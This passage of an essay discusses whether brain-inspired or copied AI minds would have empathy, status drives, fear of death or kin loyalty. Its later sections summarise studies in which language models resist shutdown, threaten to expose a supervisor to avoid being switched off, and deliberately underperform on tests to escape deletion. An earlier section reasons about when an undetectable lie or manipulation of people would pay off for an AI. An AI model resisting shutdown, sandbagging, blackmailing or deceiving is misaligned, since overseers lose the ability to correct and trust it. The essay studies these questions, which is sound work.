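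Some engineers have tried to reduce the difference between how a model represents itself and how it represents others. In *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (2025), researchers at the company AE Studio trained language models so that their internal activity was more similar when processing a statement about themselves and the same statement about someone else. They tested the models on a story in which the model is supposed to protect a valuable object and a burglar asks which room to search. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model and from 100% to 2.7% in the largest.

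This is a large improvement in honesty, but it isn't evidence of compassion. The honest answer helps a burglar, and a model might give it because it no longer fully distinguishes the burglar's wishes from its own. Byrnes's circuit depends on that distinction. The flag marks a feeling as someone else's, so Hana can help Leo without concluding that she is the one in trouble.

Another approach gives agents a condition of their own to maintain. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man trained simulated agents this way. Some agents could observe a partner's condition, and others had their own condition linked to the partner's. Only the linked agents learned to help. This parallels the findings on psychopathy in a simple form, since knowing about a partner's distress made no difference unless it also affected the agent's own welfare.

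Such an agent helps because its partner's trouble has become its own, so it has the same incentive to break the link that a person has to look away from someone suffering. The experimenters also decided who was linked to whom, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues hope vulnerable agents would form such links on their own with useful or reliable partners. None of these methods yet produces the steady concern that the altruists seem to have for strangers who can do nothing for them.

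Engineers building Byrnes's circuit would first have to identify an AI's concepts of human emotions. They could give the AI similar emotions and let it learn the concepts from those, as Hana does. Or they could let it watch many videos of people, then search its network for the concepts it forms. Byrnes now leans towards the second method, despite his doubts about such searches. If engineers stop updating their labels for these concepts, the concepts may change until the labels no longer fit. If they keep updating the labels from some measure of human happiness, the AI may find situations in which the measure is high but people are not happy.

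### How to test the circuit

To find the flag, Byrnes suggests locating the brainstem cells that detect faces, mapping the cells they connect to, and studying those one at a time. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would speed this up. The right cells should respond to the sight, sound and smell of another mouse, and to a cue the mouse has learned to associate with an absent companion.

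Silencing those cells should make an animal indifferent to a companion's distress without changing its reactions to its own pain. If the animal still helped as before, and simple cues such as squeaks couldn't explain why, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. Another experiment could switch the friend–enemy cells from friend to enemy and keep everything else the same. If Byrnes is right about the circuit, an animal that had been working to free a companion should then start working to keep it trapped, at least in a species capable of spite.

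Byrnes's most distinctive prediction about people is that they briefly turn their attention away from their own bodies. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly the brain responds to each heartbeat just after someone makes eye contact. If the response never dipped, even in people who reacted with obvious compassion, Byrnes would need another way to explain how the brain separates their feelings from the other person's. His account also implies that people who are bad at sensing their own bodies should have trouble sharing other people's feelings. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* is relevant to this possibility because it examines the role of bodily awareness in psychopathy.

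Artificial agents would allow a cleaner test. Engineers could give two agents the same detectors, assessors and rewards, but have only the first agent's assessors pause their learning while it attends to others. Byrnes's account predicts that the second agent would sympathise at first and then gradually stop. If both kept caring equally, the pause would be unnecessary, and empathy would be easier to build than he thinks.

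## Would such minds seek status and dominance?

People can gain status in a group by being admired or feared. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White called the first kind prestige and the second dominance. People freely give prestige to a skilled surgeon, for example, because they want to learn from her. They watch and copy her, and defer to her in return for her company. A bully gains dominance by threatening those who don't give way.

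*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on this work to distinguish the wish to be imitated from the motives behind dominance. It also notes that males challenge one another more when their testosterone is high, but that culture and context determine what counts as a challenge. An engineer who copied the hormone's effect would therefore copy only part of the behaviour, and the AI would have to learn the rest.

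### What decides which mouse wins

Laboratory research on rank mostly concerns dominance in rodents. In the tube test, two mice meet in a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that backs out loses. Choi, Jeong and Koo (2024), in their review *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, report that the resulting ranking within a cage stays fairly stable from day to day and predicts the winners of other contests. In one, mice spend half an hour on a floor at 0 °C and then compete for a small spot heated to 34 °C.

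Researchers can change which mouse wins a dominance contest by altering activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Stimulating neurons there with light moves a mouse up the ranking, and inhibiting them moves it down. Strengthening or weakening the connections from the thalamus to this area has the same effects. Winning also seems to strengthen these connections, which would help a winner keep winning. The results were less clear in a later replication, *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, where prefrontal stimulation made mice push significantly more, but low-ranking mice only tended to rise in rank.

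Stimulation might make a mouse push harder by making it more persistent, without making it care more about rank. *Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice* describes prefrontal cells that become active during pushing, which is consistent with those cells helping to produce effort. So these results don't necessarily contradict Byrnes, who assigns the prefrontal cortex to the Learning Subsystem and expects a copied cortex to have no drives.

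Deeper parts of the brain also affect rank. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports that mice rose in rank when researchers stimulated a group of midbrain neurons just before the test. Choi and colleagues also describe prefrontal cells that connect to the hypothalamus, and stimulating some of these made rats bite intruders more. The cortex could be learning when a contest is worth the effort while deeper circuits make winning rewarding. If so, an AI modeled only on the cortex could compete but would need some other reason to do so. The tube test also provides little evidence about prestige, because mice don't back out of the tube out of admiration for their opponents.

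### A hidden motive or a side effect

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue that people seek status in much of what they do, including giving to charity. People hide this motive even from themselves, because someone who believes in their own generosity is better at convincing others of it.

Byrnes agrees that people want status, but he thinks it is too abstract to be an inborn goal. Such a goal would run into the symbol grounding problem, because no circuit in the hypothalamus could identify which pattern in the cortex stands for being respected at work. He rejects inborn self-deception for a similar reason. He thinks genes can't make a learning brain unaware of one particular motive, just as a programmer couldn't edit an image classifier's training code so that the classifier failed only on the tyres of one model of car.

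Byrnes traces the wish for prestige to Approval Reward, the pleasure people feel when someone they like feels good about them. Suppose Hana brings Leo good news. If status were her real goal, she would enjoy this because he would think more highly of her afterwards. On Byrnes's account, Leo's pleasure as he listens is already rewarding to her, and any gain in status is extra. He concedes that the two theories usually predict the same behaviour.

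Approval Reward also leads Hana to claim credit and avoid blame, which can make her helpful but can also make her flatter Leo or hide bad news from him. It makes her follow the norms of people she admires. Thirteen-year-olds, for instance, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. She develops pride because she can imagine Leo's approval when he isn't there. Byrnes suspects that people imagine approval like this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

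Approval alone doesn't easily explain why people punish those who break norms, since someone must have started punishing before anyone could admire them for it. Byrnes suggests that anger came first. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents must choose one, each sister threatens to spoil the other's evening, and they may begin to treat each other as enemies. Onlookers learn that people get angry with those who oppose what they value. Someone can then show others that she values honesty by getting angry with a liar. An AI with Approval Reward but no capacity for anger would have to learn from people that punishment can win approval.

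Byrnes attributes dominance to a separate drive to be feared, which he thinks has its own circuit.

### What a partial copy would want

If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy Approval Reward and leave out the drive to be feared. The resulting AI would want admiration but would not enjoy intimidating anyone, although it might still threaten a rival to keep its admirers. An AI with only the drive to be feared would enjoy making others back down and feel no shame about it.

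Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward. He uses this to explain why they often appeal for pity, as the psychologist Martha Stout observed. Most people are reluctant to look pathetic, but a sociopath doesn't mind. If some sociopaths still enjoy being feared, then the drive to be feared can exist without the drive for approval.

Engineers might also try to keep an AI's helpfulness and remove its ambition. Byrnes's theory implies that this would be difficult, because the same reward produces both. Hanson and Simler's theory suggests a similar difficulty, since much of the helpfulness may be a way of gaining status.

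The theories make different predictions about an AI that serves only strangers who will never meet it again or tell anyone about it. If its reward depended on its future standing, it would learn that kindness to these strangers brought no reward. If it had Approval Reward, each stranger's gratitude would be rewarding at the time, so it would have a reason to stay kind. People often help strangers they will never see again, but this doesn't show which theory is right, because human motives evolved in small groups where others usually heard how a person had behaved.

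### Approval without the risk of being caught

An AI with Approval Reward might behave well only while people could catch it misbehaving. Byrnes has argued both sides of this question in an imaginary dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist holds that the wish for approval produces cooperation only among people of similar power. Suppose a lie would gain an AI 1 unit of reward and getting caught would lose it 50. The AI would gain on average by lying whenever the chance of getting caught was below 2%, and an AI far cleverer than the people judging it could often keep the chance that low. Powerful people already surround themselves with flatterers, and such an AI could go further by manipulating people into adoring it, or even by altering their brains so that they could adore it more.

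The optimist replies that people also act from pride. They try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon hero, and a cartoon hero can't be brainwashed into lowering his standards. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, which seems to support the pessimist. But he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his self-image as honest and correct.

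If the AI lost 2 units of pride whenever it lied, whether or not anyone found out, it would refuse to tell a lie that gained it 1. It would still tell an undetectable lie that gained it 10, and a more powerful AI would have more to gain from lying. To prevent all such lies, pride would have to outweigh the largest temptation the AI would ever face.

An AI's unease about lying would also have to last. A gut feeling can persist after someone knows it is unfounded, as when a person sitting on a sealed box stays anxious about the spider inside. But an AI that kept learning might lose its unease after a thousand undetected lies. Engineers could stop its gut reactions from changing, but then it couldn't adapt them to new technologies and ideas. Byrnes finds both options unattractive and hasn't settled on a solution.

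The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed humble. But Lee had to deal with voters, colleagues and foreign governments, so his example is weak evidence about how a mind with no rivals would behave.

Byrnes concludes that pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way. An AI might come to value honesty because someone it admires values it. But that person would also approve when the AI merely seemed honest, and seeming honest is easier to learn. He would rather give the AI an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. It would then admire people who shared that delight and take pride in being like them, much as someone who loves wine may come to admire connoisseurs and take pride in becoming one. Such an AI would tell people the truth even when they didn't want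 to hear it.

He admits that the plan is convoluted and that the AI would have a temperament much like his own. The evidence for the plan is mostly the introspection of one scrupulous man. A delight in understanding doesn't guarantee truthfulness towards others. Some scientists who seemed to love discovery have faked their results, even though their colleagues might have caught them.

### Hierarchies among language-model agents

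In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic experiment on deference. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano separately rated how positive a film review was. Barkett then told each copy its partner's rank, showed it both ratings and let it revise its own. When one copy was called a senior expert and team leader while the other was called a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When their ranks were equal, the two copies did so in 44% and 43% of trials. In a pilot study where Barkett described only the copies' credentials, the gap was 6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

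Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model deferred in 74% to 78% of trials, whatever its rank. The stronger model deferred in 76% of trials when their ranks were equal but only 37% when it was senior. When the weaker model was senior, both deferred about three quarters of the time, so the hierarchy didn't reverse. Barkett infers that differences in ability outweigh rank. However, a model could count as deferring only if the models' initial ratings differed, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models. This could explain some of the extra deference in the mixed pairs.

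The prompts in the main experiment told the models whose judgement should carry more weight, so the junior model may have deferred only because it was following instructions. The models also had no opportunity to seek a higher rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-round simulation of a village of 18 agents, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3, in which no agent was assigned authority. The agents proposed how to divide up work, and nobody had to accept a proposal. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. The agents that proposed most had the most authority, whereas wealth and the amount of communication had no reliable independent effect. This may be partly because an agent that makes more proposals has more chances of seeing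 one adopted. The agents also had built-in modules for judging one another's behaviour, including signs of status and power, so the hierarchy didn't come from the language model alone.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence on a much larger scale. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied its first 12 days, during which about 15,000 accounts posted or commented. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (all accounts have the same amount) to 1 (one account has everything). The index was 0.601 for posts but 0.992 for upvotes, so a tiny minority of accounts received nearly all the upvotes. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds that a tenth of the agents received almost half of all interactions.

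A steep hierarchy can form even if no agent seeks status. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook's agents largely ignored feedback and that none stayed influential for long. An agent with Approval Reward should write more of whatever earns upvotes. But these agents may also have been poor at learning from feedback, so their indifference is only weak evidence about what they wanted. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that posting more often did not bring more influence, whereas making more proposals did in Ji's village. Price and colleagues caution that people may have written or prompted some of the posts.

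Simple feedback can produce a hierarchy even without language models. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents with higher standing more often take the role of speaker, which raises their standing further. A hierarchy among brain-inspired AIs would therefore not by itself show that they had inherited a drive for status. It would be stronger evidence if an AI gave up computing time it needed for its work in exchange for a title that brought no other benefit.

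### Rank when minds can be copied

Rank can make everyone better off by preventing fights. Suppose two AIs both want an hour on a computer that is worth 10 units to each, and each would lose 6 units by fighting over it, whoever wins. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect to end up 1 unit worse off by fighting. If the lower-ranked AI gives way instead, it gains and loses nothing and the other gains 10, so both do better than they could expect to by fighting. Choi and colleagues note that rank reduces fighting among mice in the same way.

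Competing for rank can also waste resources, because one mind can rise only if another falls. If 100 AIs each used a tenth of their computing time to impress the others, their ranks might not change. Approval Reward could cause this waste even among AIs that had no wish to harm one another. A drive to be feared would be worse, because an AI that enjoyed making others back down would have a reason to reopen disputes that rank had already settled.

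Copying would change how minds gain prestige. People defer to a great surgeon partly because her skill is rare and takes years to learn. If anyone could run another copy of her, they would have less reason to seek her favour, and admiration for one copy would apply equally to the rest. People might instead defer to whoever controlled permission to make copies. Copying could also make dominance less stable, since a mind that lost a fight could return with a hundred copies of itself.

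Rank also depends on memory. A mouse that keeps losing learns to retreat, but an AI restored from a backup made before its defeats would challenge the winner again. An AI that could edit its memories might sincerely remember victories that never happened. To keep ranks stable, such minds would need a shared record of past disputes that none of them could alter, and they might fight over who maintained it.

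Differences in speed would make rank a poor guide to ability. A mind running a thousand times faster than the others could gain almost three years of experience in a day and answer every question before they had finished reading it. If authority went to whoever made the most proposals, as in Ji's village, the mind with the fastest computer could end up in charge even if its ideas were no better than anyone else's.

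## Would minds that can be copied fear death?

The phrase "fear of death" covers several reactions with different sources. Pain, suffocation, heights and predators trigger inborn alarm reactions, even in animals and babies that have no concept of death. People learn that concept later. They also dread leaving the people they love and the work they have begun. A brain-inspired AI could have any one of these reactions without the others, and a backup would not affect them all equally.

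### Alarms that need no concept of death

Evolution seems to have prepared humans for particular dangers. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* cites a finding that nine-month-old infants associate snakes, but not other animals, with a frightened voice. In a 1960 experiment by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, most crawling babies refused to cross glass above a visible drop, although later research suggests this wariness depends partly on crawling experience.

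Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood of anyone who can't breathe, and *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* describes the hypothesis that inhaling the gas triggers an evolved suffocation alarm. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave 64 healthy volunteers air containing different amounts of carbon dioxide. Higher doses made the volunteers feel worse, and the feeling matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

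The patient S.M. shows that a person can lose one of these alarms and keep another. She has normal intelligence, but a rare disease has destroyed her amygdala, a brain structure that helps to produce fear. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. Yet she held one for over three minutes and asked 15 times to touch a larger one, though the staff warned her that it could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10, and she said she was curious. At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark and startled an actor dressed as a monster by poking the actor in the head.

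S.M. also scored near the bottom on fear questionnaires that covered situations such as dying. Attackers have threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she remembers feeling upset and angry but not afraid.

In a later experiment, S.M. and two other women with similar damage took one breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), all three gasped, panicked and tried to rip off their masks. The lead researcher said they were "scared for their lives". They had shown no fear beforehand, whereas many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat while waiting. Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked, so an intact amygdala may normally restrain this panic.

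Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, retested the other two women, identical twins, with a drug that acts like adrenaline. Both felt their hearts pound and became anxious. Only one felt breathless, and she alone had a panic attack. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but the difference suggests that panic depends on which signals from the body a person can feel.

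Researchers disagree about what the amygdala does. In an article from the Martinos Center, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that it isn't necessary for fear and instead helps people learn about threats and rewards. Even if she is right, the suffocation alarm survived amygdala damage that left S.M. with almost no fear of snakes or attackers.

### Knowing that one will die

*Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises an influential account of how awareness of death affects people. Humans, like other animals, are inclined to preserve themselves, but they are also clever enough to know that they will die, and this knowledge could cause constant terror. People control this terror through self-esteem, close relationships and shared beliefs that promise some kind of immortality, such as heaven or a nation that will outlive them.

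If this is right, people should defend their culture more strongly after a reminder of death. In a 1994 study by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who imagined watching television.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with over 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, some of which followed a procedure that experts on the theory had approved. The two groups differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Supporters of the theory objected that the plan had called for at least 40 people in each group, and they found a significant effect when they counted only the laboratories that met this target. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) then analysed the data under 45 rules for which participants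 to include, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports further failures to reproduce it.

The theory's claim that reminders of death make people think about death has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) worked with 22 laboratories and asked people to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death then came up with more death-related words in a word puzzle. But there is little good evidence that such reminders make people cling to their culture.

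The failed replications weaken the case for expecting any mind that understands death to defend its group's beliefs, though they don't show that people are unafraid of death. The theory assumes that the animal already wants to preserve itself, so it gives no reason to think that knowledge of death would frighten a mind without that desire.

Byrnes's symbol grounding problem supports the same conclusion. An inborn circuit can't learn to recognise death by experiencing it, because no animal survives to use the lesson. The dread of death must therefore come from things people have lived through, such as pain, breathlessness and separation. S.M. knew that most people would find the horror films frightening, but she enjoyed them. She is an imperfect test, though, because she felt terror before the disease took hold in adolescence and she still gets angry when someone tries to harm her. Her anger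 suggests that a mind can object to being killed without being afraid.

### What a design without a body would keep

An AI modelled only on the cortex could learn everything humans know about death but lack the fear response that this knowledge can trigger in humans. It might still become attached to a project through secondary reinforcement, as people come to value money. It could then object to deletion because the project would suffer, but this objection would be closer to regret than to panic. It would probably also need some of the social instincts to dread leaving particular people.

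Engineers could copy the alarms too and connect them to something other than lungs and skin. A suffocation circuit connected to the power supply would make the AI panic when the voltage dropped. But the circuit would not respond if an operator deleted the AI while the power stayed on, just as a person going under general anaesthetic doesn't feel suffocated. An alarm for deletion would have to recognise a learned concept, which raises the symbol grounding problem again.

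An emulation of a human would keep every part of the fear. Its builders would have to send its simulated brainstem a normal carbon dioxide reading, since a faulty one might leave it in permanent panic. Telling a panicking emulation that it had a backup might not help much. The women in the carbon dioxide experiment tore at their masks even though they had agreed to take part and were with doctors.

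### Copies that exist for an hour

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts that emulations would routinely create short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs, to do a few hours' work and then end. He expects them to regard the ending as forgetting, not as death. He compares a spur to a person who goes to a party after taking a drug that will prevent them from remembering it.

Hanson also expects competition to favour emulations that are comfortable with this arrangement, because they can take on more kinds of work. This could happen even if every ending really were a death, because employers would still prefer copies that accepted it calmly.

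Whether calm about death would be reasonable depends on what counts as survival. Suppose a firm running an emulation of Hana saves a backup at nine o'clock, lets her work until ten, deletes her and then starts the backup.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person's life. He held that being the same person does not matter in itself. On this view, the firm has destroyed one hour of Hana's memories and plans, out of about 263,000 hours of life if she is 30.

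Parfit had been in a similar position when he took sleeping pills that erased his memory of the half hour before he fell asleep. If he solved a problem during that half hour, he would have to write himself a letter about it, as though to another person. Hana would likewise lose any idea that she didn't write down before ten. Few people would regard such a pill as fatal, which supports Hanson's comparison.

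But the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain. On the biological theories Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading*, a person survives only if their brain or body does. If such a theory is right, the original Hana was never in the computer, so deleting the emulation can't kill her, though it might kill somebody else. If a digital mind is the particular process running on a machine, then the mind that worked from nine to ten has died and the backup is its twin. Chalmers points out that if someone killed him, the survival of a perfect twin might be some consolation, but he would still be dead.

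On a third kind of theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. At half past nine, the Hana of nine o'clock survives as the working copy. After ten, she survives as the restored backup. If the firm had started the backup at nine and run it alongside the working copy, the two would have had equally good claims to be her. So Hana's fate could depend on what was happening on another computer, which Chalmers says some people find unacceptable.

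Chalmers also gives an argument against Hanson's view. Suppose engineers upload Dave without harming his brain. The original man still seems to be Dave, and the upload seems to be someone else. But if so, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn the upload into Dave. Similarly, if a backup running beside Hana would not be her, deleting her shouldn't make it her. Parfit would reply that it doesn't matter which one is Hana, because the backup preserves nearly everything worth preserving. Chalmers leans towards a psychological view of survival, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to be uploaded destructively.

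On any of these views, restoring the backup does not undo what Hana felt during the hour, including any pain.

Accepting Parfit's view might reduce the learned part of the fear. He wrote that it made his own death seem less bad to him, although he expected always to have some doubts about the view. It would have less effect on an emulation's alarms, which might never go off if the firm ended each copy without warning or discomfort.

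Minds that didn't fear deletion would be harder to deter. A threat to destroy one copy would mean little to a mind with a recent backup, so it might join fights that a person would avoid. It would have more reason to protect its backups, and a rival that could erase them all could seriously threaten it. Restoring backups could also disrupt cooperation. If Hana promised Leo at half past nine to share a computer, a Hana restored at ten from an earlier backup would know nothing about the promise.

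### Tests of shutdown in language models

Today's language models have no suffocation alarm and no copied hypothalamus, but some of them resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that they would be shut down before they finished. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when that instruction took priority over everything else.

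Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes resistance to shutdown in a similar test to conflicting instructions. At first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 trials, though even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. The model's written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the maths. When the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, it complied every time, even after they told it that it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

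A commenter objected that a model can see that survival serves its goals and still give more weight to a clear instruction. Compliance would then show obedience without ruling out that the model reasons about survival. The objection is fair as far as survival is a means to a goal, but the results still count against a strong fear of death, which should have appeared when the researchers threatened to wipe the model.

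In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, and that role-playing remains a possible explanation.

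The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model tries to preserve itself. Fortune (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that a model hardly ever schemed to preserve itself unless the prompt stressed the importance of its goals, which business users' prompts almost never do. Yang's experiment in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that merely mentioning another model raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

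In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive but were not told to survive. When GPT-4o was starving beside another starving agent, it attacked that agent in 83% of trials. Calling the simulation a game cut this to 17%. When told to fetch treasure, GPT-4o obeyed in every trial if the route was safe, but in only 33% if it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always obeyed on both routes. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival habits from training on human text. The percentages appear to come from only six trials per condition, so the differences between models may be partly chance.

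### A larger study of motives

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated person gave an agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept shutdown, report its own fault or give up computing power. In 26.4% of almost 7,000 runs, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), while shutdown ranked near the middle among the types of decision.

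When they resisted, agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be misleading, but changes to the scenarios affected some of these more than others. When agents faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%.

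Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in who or what would be harmed. In one pair, agents deliberately did badly on a short test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, but in 5% when it would not. In another, an agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary software tool (64%) as when it threatened the agents themselves (51%). Much of what looks like self-preservation is therefore concern for something else, but such concern does not easily explain the results on the short test.

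### Separating fear from imitation and planning

A language model can learn to argue for its own survival from text alone, without a built-in fear mechanism. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that argued against shutdown because it would destroy working relationships and leave work unfinished. The models then made similar arguments in new scenarios. Human writing is full of characters who fight to stay alive, so ordinary training could have a similar but weaker effect.

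Imitation could explain why agents did badly on purpose when a good score threatened them, and means-end reasoning could explain why Gemini complied once it had finished its maths. Neither result requires fear. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" is harder to interpret, because the word might have changed the character the model was playing but also implied that nobody would really die.

Two experiments would help show why an agent resists shutdown. Researchers could convince the agent that a replacement would finish its task equally well. If it had resisted only to get the task done, it should stop resisting. They could also train an agent without any human writing about death or survival. If the resistance came from imitating people, this agent should not resist. The second experiment is impractical for a large language model, because so much human writing reflects the wish to live, but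 it would be feasible for a small brain-inspired agent that grew up in a simulated world.

An agent with a working alarm should still resist after both changes, at least when it notices a cue that triggers the alarm. Researchers could then look for an internal signal that rises with the threat, and block that signal. If the agent stopped resisting but could still plan as well as before, its resistance would have depended on something like fear. The agent would then resemble the twin who felt no breathlessness and did not panic.

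## Would kin altruism extend to copies?

Kin altruism is the willingness to help relatives at a cost to oneself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour it, given that relatives share genes. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* states his rule as

r > c/b

or equivalently rb > c. Here r is the relatedness between the helper and the relative, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both measured in surviving offspring. Suppose an act of help costs 1 and brings a benefit of 1.5. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the benefit counts as only 0.75 and selection works against helping. An identical copy has a relatedness of 1, so the benefit counts as the full 1.5 and the tendency to help spreads.

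Under this rule, copies should evolve to be more devoted to one another than any human family, but that would take many generations. A newly copied mind has the motives of the mind it came from. Even among animals, clones vary in how much they help one another. Some aphids reproduce by cloning and produce soldiers that die defending the colony. Nine-banded armadillos usually give birth to identical quadruplets, but biologists have found little sign that the four help one another.

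The benefit also has to leave outsiders with less. A lineage is all the copies that descend from one digital mind, including copies of copies. If a lineage's members compete only with one another for a fixed number of machines, whatever one copy gains, another loses, so their generosity can't make the lineage larger.

### How people recognise kin

Nobody can see genes, so a mind that favours its relatives needs another way to identify them. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) asked over 600 people about their siblings, including how long they had lived together, how often they helped them and how disgusting they would find sex with them. The researchers proposed that the brain keeps a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an unconscious estimate of relatedness that raises both generosity and sexual aversion.

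They found evidence for two cues. The stronger is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Older siblings who had seen this were more altruistic towards the younger child (a correlation of 0.32), and once the researchers accounted for this, the years the siblings had lived together made almost no difference. Among younger siblings, who can't have seen their elders as newborns, the years of living together predicted how much they helped.

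Conscious beliefs about relatedness mattered much less. People were more altruistic toward siblings they had lived with longer, even when they believed the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. These are correlations, so some other cue that closely tracks these two cues might be responsible.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that the cues must be inborn, because a brain could learn which signs indicate relatedness only if it already knew who its relatives were. This closely resembles Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. The solution also resembles the gosling's, since a crude detector is enough if it usually identifies the right individual.

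Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where unrelated children once slept in communal houses from infancy, show what happens when the detector is wrong. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim. None was between two people who had been in the same children's group throughout their first six years. In later interviews, many people from kibbutzim remembered being attracted to members of their group, so the marriage records may exaggerate the sexual aversion among peers. In 2012 Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that people from kibbutzim were more altruistic towards the peers they had lived with longest.

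*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* similarly finds that living together influences sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness does. According to *Family ties*, the consensus is that humans and other primates identify kin mainly by this kind of association.

### Memories in common, but no childhood together

Suppose a firm copies an emulation of Hana, who is 30. Both Hanas remember their mother feeding their baby brother, so both still feel like his sister. But neither remembers the other, so by the two cues they are strangers. Each knows that they are more alike than any siblings, but the evidence from adopted siblings and stepsiblings suggests that such knowledge has little influence on the detector.

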